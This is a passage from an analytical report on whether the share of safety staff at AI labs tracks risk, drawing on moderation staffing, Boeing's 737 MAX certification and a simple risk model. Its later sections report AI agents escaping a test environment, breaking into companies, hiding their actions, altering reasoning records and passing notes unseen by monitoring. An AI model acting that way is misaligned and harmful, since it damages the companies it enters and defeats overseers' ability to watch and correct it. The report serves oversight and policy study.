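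The same report gives the number of Facebook users in each country, so readers can calculate the number of staff per user. The table shows this figure for five languages. Its last column gives the percentage of posts Meta restored after its automated systems had acted against them on Facebook, a rough measure of mistakes.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automated decisions reversed |
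|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million (Slovakia) | 48,000 | 9.8% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million (Italy) | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Romanian | 84 | 12.6 million (Romania) | 150,000 | 6.0% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million (Poland) | 181,000 | 9.7% |

Each Polish reviewer has about three times as many users as each German reviewer, a difference that the figure of 40,000 doesn't show. The reviewers also work on Instagram, so the true number of users per reviewer is higher. Yet Meta reversed a smaller share of its automated decisions in Polish. This doesn't show that fewer reviewers make better decisions, because reversals depend partly on how many people complain and don't measure harmful posts that Meta left up.

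### Where the legal definition fell short

The early DSA reports were hard to compare because each company reported in its own way. TikTok, for example, gave a moderator count specifically for the EU, while Meta and X were less clear about which of their moderators worked on European posts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced standard templates, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025.

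In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first standard reports from eight platforms and found problems in all of them. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language or explaining what they did. A moderator proficient in three languages can be counted three times, so adding up the counts for each language can overstate the workforce.

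Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Its previous report had listed 310 reviewers for English. Meta had mainly switched from counting the people who worked in English to counting those who were proficient in it, but a reader comparing the two reports might conclude that it had hired thousands of English moderators. An AI lab could make the same switch by counting everyone with safety training instead of everyone who does safety work.

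Trujillo and colleagues suggest that software should check the reports before companies publish them. A simple rule that no language can have more moderators than the total would have caught X's mistake, but not Meta's change, which was a matter of interpretation. To deal with changes like Meta's, regulators need clearer instructions and probably someone to compare each report with the last one.

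Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal power to demand staffing figures from X. X disclosed that 1,213 trust and safety staff, including contractors, had left since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said these figures had never been public before.

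The total fell by about 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849, but the number of trust and safety engineers fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. Contract moderators made up most of the total and their number fell much less, so the overall figure did not show that the company had lost most of the engineers who built its safety systems. A regulator that asked an AI lab only for its total safety staff could miss a similar cut to a small research team.

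Inman Grant said the job cuts and X's decision to reinstate thousands of banned accounts had together created a "perfect storm" for harmful content. That is plausible, but the evidence can't separate the two causes. If hate speech rose after both changes, it might have risen because fewer people were removing it or because more people were posting it.

### Moderators and harmful posts

Nobody has tested the effect of moderators as thoroughly as McHugh and colleagues tested Queensland's nursing rule. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a simulation based on Twitter to estimate that, with the staffing Twitter reported, prompt moderation would prevent 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages.

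The benefit of an extra moderator varies greatly by language. In Indonesian and Turkish, fairly small teams could review most hateful tweets, but in English, Twitter would need thousands of moderators before the share reviewed rose much. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets across eight languages would cost about 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. These results depend on assumptions, including that three people review each tweet and that each reviewer gets through 100 tweets an hour.

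Better software can also reduce harm without any new staff. Meta estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% of views on Facebook to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits changes to its detection technology. Nudity's share of views on Instagram appeared to rise over the same period, but Meta attributes this to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Better training can therefore make a safety record look worse, because reviewers notice more violations.

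AI labs also rely on automated filters to detect misuse, so a fall in safeguards staff per user wouldn't necessarily mean weaker protection. The staffing figure would be more useful alongside an estimate of how much misuse gets through. That estimate is harder for a lab to produce, because someone planning a cyberattack may spread the work over many innocent-looking requests.

### Boeing's internal certification unit

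A company can have many safety staff and still give them little independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but the law allows it to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees, called authorised representatives, did this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system called MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down. Official investigators then examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an international review that counted 45 people in the FAA office overseeing Boeing, 24 of them engineers. There were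 33 authorised representatives for every person in that office. Other official counts put the office at 42 and 47 people, which makes little difference to the ratio.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

Boeing surveyed its representatives that same month. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere, the committee makes the stronger claim that the 39% had experienced such pressure. Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

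The representatives also had less contact with the regulator than their predecessors, who had dealt directly with someone at the FAA. Under a new system, which the FAA introduced partly to reduce the number of questions its experts received, the representatives went through Boeing's managers instead. In 2016 one representative questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and how pilots would cope. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that the system broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments, but nobody passed the concern on to the FAA.

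More representatives would not have solved this problem, because one of them had already noticed the danger. The records show where the warning stopped being passed on. The committee argues that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have recognised that MCAS could overpower other controls, though nobody can be sure of that.

The committee's report examines one failure in detail, so it can't show how often delegation leads to accidents. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were approving much of their own work. The committee didn't examine how other manufacturers ran their units. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, although the international review reached similar conclusions about the FAA's limited staffing and signs of pressure on Boeing's representatives.

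The problem continued after the crashes. In 2021 an FAA official wrote that the structure of Boeing's unit gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Boeing had also agreed to a $1.21 million settlement over cases that included alleged pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In 2024 government auditors found that the FAA's efforts to address Boeing's production problems and allegations of undue pressure were "not effective" (AIN's *DOT IG*, 2024).

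Safety staff at AI labs also depend for their pay and promotion on the company they check. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they don't formally act for a regulator and have no detailed certification rules to test a model against. They may therefore have even less protection when they disagree with a manager, though this depends on how much authority the lab gives them. Contact with outsiders can also cause conflict, as in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

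A lab could tell outsiders more about its safety staff's independence by publishing who appoints them, whom they may contact without a manager's permission, and how many report pressure to change their findings. An anonymous survey would be a cheap way to count reports of pressure, but a lab might not want to publish a bad result. The committee received Boeing's survey from a whistleblower. An outside organisation could run the survey instead, but enough people would still have to answer. When the FAA's contractor surveyed the agency's own aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, only a quarter replied.

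## Does a larger share of safety staff mean lower risk?

Nobody has compared safety staffing at AI labs with the labs' failures the way researchers have compared nurse staffing with patient deaths. The case for the headcount share therefore depends mostly on reasoning, though some of it is strong.

A large safety team is better evidence of a lab's priorities than a promise is, because safety researchers are scarce and expensive. Hiring 100 more at $500,000 each would cost a lab $50 million a year in pay. Building a team also takes months, whereas a lab can move chips to a safety project in an afternoon and move them back the next day.

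Very small teams also can't do some kinds of work. Watching a lab's AI agents day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even with no absences. Studies also take a lot of staff time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A study of that size would take up most or all of the working time of the two or three safety staff reported at xAI for those 11 weeks.

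A sudden fall in safety staff is easier to interpret than the number of staff at any one time. If an analyst uses the same definition before and after, most disagreements about whom to count apply equally to both numbers. When about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left within months, outsiders had good reason to ask what had changed, whether or not 30 was the right starting figure.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend 14 measures for tracking how AI is changing AI research, including researcher headcount. They want labs to break headcount down by team and leave out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Personnel departments already hold the numbers, they note. They worry that a lab with fewer researchers may have too few people who understand its systems well enough to notice mistakes.

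### How the share and the risk can rise together

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the share isn't a measure of risk, despite these arguments. Let the hazard, *H*, be the number of serious failures that a lab's models would cause in a year if nobody intervened. Let *m* be the fraction of those failures that the lab misses. The risk, *R* = *H* × *m*, is the number of serious failures that get through in an average year.

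Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees doubles its safety staff while its models become more capable and it uses them more widely.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 |
| Headcount share | 2% | 4% |
| Hazard (failures a year without intervention) | 1 | 3 |
| Missed fraction | 20% | 14% |
| Risk (failures a year that get through) | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The share has doubled, but the risk has more than doubled, from one serious failure every five years to about one every two and a half years. The new staff were still worth hiring, because without them the lab would have kept missing 20% of failures and the risk would have risen to 0.60 serious failures a year.

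The headcount share itself has no effect on risk in this model, so hiring more salespeople would lower the share but leave the risk at 0.42.

The result depends mainly on how fast the hazard grows and how much each new employee reduces the missed fraction. The table assumes that the missed fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of safety staff, so doubling the staff divides it by about 1.4. That could happen if existing staff already catch the obvious failures and new staff have to look for harder ones. More generally, the missed fraction with *S* safety staff could be 20% × (*S*/100)^(−*a*), where a higher *a* means extra staff help more.

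| Value of *a* | Missed fraction with 200 staff | Risk after the hazard triples | Staff needed to keep risk at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.42 | 900 (18%) |
| 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 300 (6%) |
| 2 | 5% | 0.15 | 173 (3.5%) |

If *a* is 2, doubling the safety staff more than offsets a tripled hazard. If *a* is 0.5, the lab would need nine times its original safety staff to offset it. Nobody has measured *a* at an AI lab, and it probably changes with the size of the team. Adding four people might make round-the-clock monitoring possible for a team of two but would change little for a team of 200.

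The model also assumes that safety staff catch failures but don't prevent them. But alignment researchers try to make AI models less likely to fail. If their work limited the rise in the hazard to 50%, the risk would be 1.5 × 14%, or 21%, almost the same as before the lab doubled its staff.

A tripled hazard is also an assumption, though there is evidence that capabilities have been growing faster. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other labs gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Faster progress on tests doesn't translate directly into more dangerous failures. A model that is twice as capable could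 be ten times as dangerous if it has just learned to break into computers, or no more dangerous if it has only become better at arithmetic.

### Authority to delay a release

In the model, the lab prevents every failure that safety staff notice, but in practice someone has to act on what they find. Suppose the 200 safety staff notice 86% of failures, but managers overrule them a quarter of the time. The lab then prevents only 64.5% of failures, and the risk is 3 × 35.5%, or about 1.07. That is higher than the 0.60 the lab would have with its original 100 staff if managers always listened to them.

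Labs have stopped work over safety concerns. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months. The pause and the release that OpenAI shelved soon afterwards are good evidence that somebody at the company can halt a project. They don't show whether safety staff can do so themselves or have to persuade an executive who also worries about revenue. The pause also came after the escape, and the authority to stop work is more useful if staff can use it beforehand, for example by refusing to let a test begin until someone has checked that the agents can't get out.

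Someone also has to decide when a model has reached a warning level. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. An outside reviewer who can only disagree afterwards has much less influence on a release than an employee who can block it, and a headcount doesn't show that difference.

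### Time and access for testing

A lab that releases models more often needs more testers to examine each one as thoroughly. Suppose 60 testers have six months to examine each new model, or 30 person-years of work per model. If the lab starts to release a model every three months, they have only 15. To keep up, the lab would need 120 testers, better tools or a rule against releasing models before testing is finished. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI was rushing between launches was largely about this pressure.

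Testers also need access to what they are testing. METR had unusually good access for an outside group. It reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica reports that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions.

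Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, particularly for a company that wants AI development to slow down. But the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for the most important steps in the argument, and a METR team twice the size would have faced the same ones.

METR's earlier public reviews show how much an assessment of risk depends on the evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, among other things, and objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive unpublished data, and METR agreed that the risk was low. The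 reports covered different models, so better access may not fully explain the change.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in may see more than METR did. For now, public knowledge of AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

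### Models inside the lab

The kind of work that safety staff do matters as much as their number. Of the 400 people at the invented lab Larkfield who do safety research, testing or safeguards, 250 are safeguards staff who watch for misuse by customers. If Larkfield's own employees use a new model for three months before its release, those 250 people may not work on it until it is released. In that case, hiring another 250 safeguards staff would raise the lab's safety share on this definition from 8% to about 12% without making the unreleased model safer.

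Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models used inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought running them with cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one. He also suspected that the tests labs publish before a release don't represent how the models are used. According to Gioino, both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running tests without some of their usual protections.

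Testers can have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards. If the model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, they can't find out how much damage it could do. But with the safeguards off, they need some other protection, such as a secure test environment and someone watching the results.

Anthropic monitors agents on its internal systems with software that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and that the software had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The monitoring covered 100% of agent activity that month, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's disclosure. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform alone.

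With full coverage, software looks at every action but may still miss bad ones. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the software missed misbehaviour. Park notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitoring detects known examples of misbehaviour, and would need independent testers to try to evade it.

Chan and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind. A lab would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a closed environment and count how often the lab's monitoring caught it. If monitoring caught 86 attempts out of 100, the missed fraction would be 14%. That fraction is a much closer measure of the model's *m* than any staff count. But a closed environment is less realistic than daily work, and an AI system ordered to misbehave may not do it the way one acting on its own would.

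### Research led by AI

As AI automates more research, headcount becomes a less reliable measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how far this has gone at that lab. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

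The 26% is work at AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

These figures are uncertain, partly because Claude is judging its own contribution and might overrate it. Park suggests having a third party or another company's model check Claude's judgments. The sample comes from written records, so it probably underrepresents decisions made in conversation, which may be some of the least automated work. Also, 26% of research and development may not account for 26% of its value. But even if the true figure were half as high, the change since February would still be very large.

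METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The Decoder reports that in June, Anthropic described a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If such a company had four safety staff, its share would be 4%, but you could infer almost nothing from that about how much safety work it did. One of the four might run thousands of agents that test models all night, while another spent the week reading the agents' reports.

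Automation also makes a fall in safety staff harder to interpret. If Larkfield cut its team of 60 testers to 30, it might have lost interest in testing, or it might have automated the routine half of the job. Chan and colleagues add that a steady headcount doesn't show that automation has stalled. People can become more valuable while AI still can't do certain steps without them, so a lab might keep hiring until it needs hardly anyone.

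### Safety work against capabilities work

The headcount share would still be a fair guide to the balance between safety and capabilities research if AI sped up both equally. But if AI sped up capabilities research more, the imbalance would grow even while the share stayed the same.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of capabilities work ten times faster but can do this for only half of safety work, because people have to check the rest carefully. Capabilities researchers become 3.6 times as productive and safety researchers 1.8 times. In a lab with 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, the safety researchers are 9.1% of the people but do only 4.8% of the work.

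The slow part of a job limits how much speeding up the rest can raise output. In the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about the productivity of Anthropic's staff, one reader noted that if half of a job isn't coding and nothing can replace that half, even infinitely fast coding at most doubles output. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Review is a large part of safety work, so this is a reason to expect safety to lag.

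Another reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that progress in safety is harder to measure. Agents can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that make it faster. This is harder to do for honesty, because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may get the same score as one that has stopped misbehaving.

There is also evidence that AI can do safety research well. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between starting performance and the best possible result. Gaugr reports that the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. That is about $22.50 an hour, far less than a safety researcher earns.

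The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the study is a good test only of safety research that has a clear score. The results also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, according to Winsome Marketing.

Anthropic's compute figures suggest that AI may even lead a larger share of safety work than of other research. Safety's share of R&D compute was 6%, and Park and IT之家 both report that it was 12% when Anthropic counted only AI-led research. If this reading is right and AI-led research used, say, a fifth of all R&D compute, then AI led 40% of safety research by compute but only about 19% of the rest. However, a few enormous capabilities training runs that people supervise closely could account for much of the difference, so we can't conclude from this that safety research is speeding up more than other research.

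Chan and colleagues suggest that labs ask their researchers how much time AI saves them and compare the safety teams' answers with those of teams that train new models. Such a survey would take little effort, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier staff survey shows how easily the answers can mislead. Chan and colleagues also call for more tests of how well AI does safety tasks, since most existing tests of AI research ability concern software engineering.

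### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies. In August, CNN reported a similar incident involving a Meta model (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company.

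The break-in counts seem to be a poor test of the headcount share, even though they come from real incidents with victims rather than from a theoretical model. In the September 2025 field survey, Anthropic had 40 people working on technical safety, Google DeepMind had 30 and Meta had 5. In these reports, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models entered three companies each, and Meta's entered one. Someone who took these numbers at face value would conclude that larger safety teams lead to more break-ins.

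Incidents during tests of dangerous capabilities can't be used to rank labs. These tests are safety work, so a lab with more safety staff probably runs more of them and has more chances for one to go wrong. A larger team is also more likely to search old records for problems, and a lab that takes safety seriously may be more willing to publish what it finds.

Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 tests, and its models get into a real system in 1% of them. Its large safety team notices and reports 8 of the 10 incidents. A rival runs 200 tests, and its models get into a real system in 5% of them. That also makes 10 incidents, but its small safety team notices and reports only 2. Each of the rival's tests is five times as likely to lead to an incident, yet the rival reports a quarter as many incidents. A third lab with nobody checking would report none, however many it had.

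Chan and colleagues expect counts of such incidents to be too low because an AI system may try to avoid detection. The Hugging Face incident supports this. According to Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, the agents tried to hide their actions and change the records of their reasoning. Agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing, and Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, disclosed the attack.

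The number of incidents that outsiders discover depends less on how hard a lab looks, but these incidents can be hard to attribute to a lab. In November, Epoch AI reported that agents had attempted exploits on its website in October while an outside company, Trajectory Labs, was running an alignment evaluation. Someone counting incidents by lab could attribute those attempts to the lab that made the model, attribute them to nobody, or leave them out because no lab was running the test.

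The incidents are more useful as evidence about causes. Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions, and OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Another 50 alignment researchers would not have changed these decisions about how to run a test unless one of the researchers had been responsible for test security and able to insist on monitoring.

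More safety staff might have helped in the months before the Hugging Face attack, when someone reading the agents' notes could have raised the alarm. Chan said that the AI tools investigators later used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". As long as such tools are unreliable, human reviewers are hard to replace, so the number of reviewers matters.

A fairer test of staffing would follow one lab for several years and compare its number of reviewers with its rate of incidents per test, using the same detection methods throughout. Even then, the models would change so much over that time that it would be hard to separate the reviewers' effect from everything else.

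### When the share becomes a target

A headcount share is most informative while nobody is trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The share would be especially prone to this because a lab can change it in many ways.

Suppose a regulator requires that core safety researchers make up 10% of a lab's employees. Larkfield has 150 among its 5,000 employees, or 3%, so it would need 500 at its current size. It could hire or retrain people to fill the gap, which is what the regulator wants. It could also retitle 350 of its safeguards and security staff as safety researchers in a week. Or it could move all 3,500 employees outside research to contractors, which would leave 150 safety researchers among 1,500 employees, or 10%. Larkfield would then meet the target even though those 3,500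 include most of its safety staff, such as the people who ban dangerous users and protect the model weights.

Measuring the share of research staff would prevent that trick, but a lab could still raise its share by automating capabilities research. Larkfield's safety researchers are 10% of its 1,500 research staff. If AI replaced half of the other 1,350, the safety share would rise to 18%, even though capabilities research might be moving faster than before. The share would fall at a lab that automated its routine safety tests and needed fewer testers.

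Even labs that tried to meet the target honestly would run into a shortage. Olson counted about 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees at four labs. Reaching 10% would take more than 700 extra people. The field survey found only about 600 full-time equivalents doing technical safety research at all the organisations it covered, including the labs. Many of the new staff would have to come from universities, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. If the institute lost its best testers to the labs they used to check, the labs' safety share would rise but outside scrutiny would weaken. Higher pay would probably attract new people to the field over several years, which might ease the shortage.

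A low minimum number of staff would be harder to object to. A rule that every leading lab must have at least 20 people testing its models for dangerous capabilities would make no difference to most of them, but it would force a lab with three safety staff to build a team that could do this testing. Unlike a required share, a fixed number gives labs no incentive to shrink the rest of their workforce, though they might still be tempted to relabel other employees as safety staff.

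Setting targets for incident counts instead of the share of safety staff could do more harm. If regulators fined labs for every break-in they reported, the cheapest way for a lab to reduce its fines would be to run fewer tests and search fewer records. A lab that dismissed its reviewers would save their salaries and report fewer incidents in the same year.
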